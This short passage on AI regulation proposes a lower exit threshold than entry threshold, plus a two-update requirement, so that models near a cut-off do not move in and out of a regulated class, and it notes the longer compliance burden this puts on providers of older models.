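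A regulator could keep models near the cut-off from moving in and out of the class with each update by setting a lower line for leaving than for entering, and by requiring a model to stay below the lower line for two updates in a row. But providers of older models would then have extra duties for longer, when those models probably earn less.
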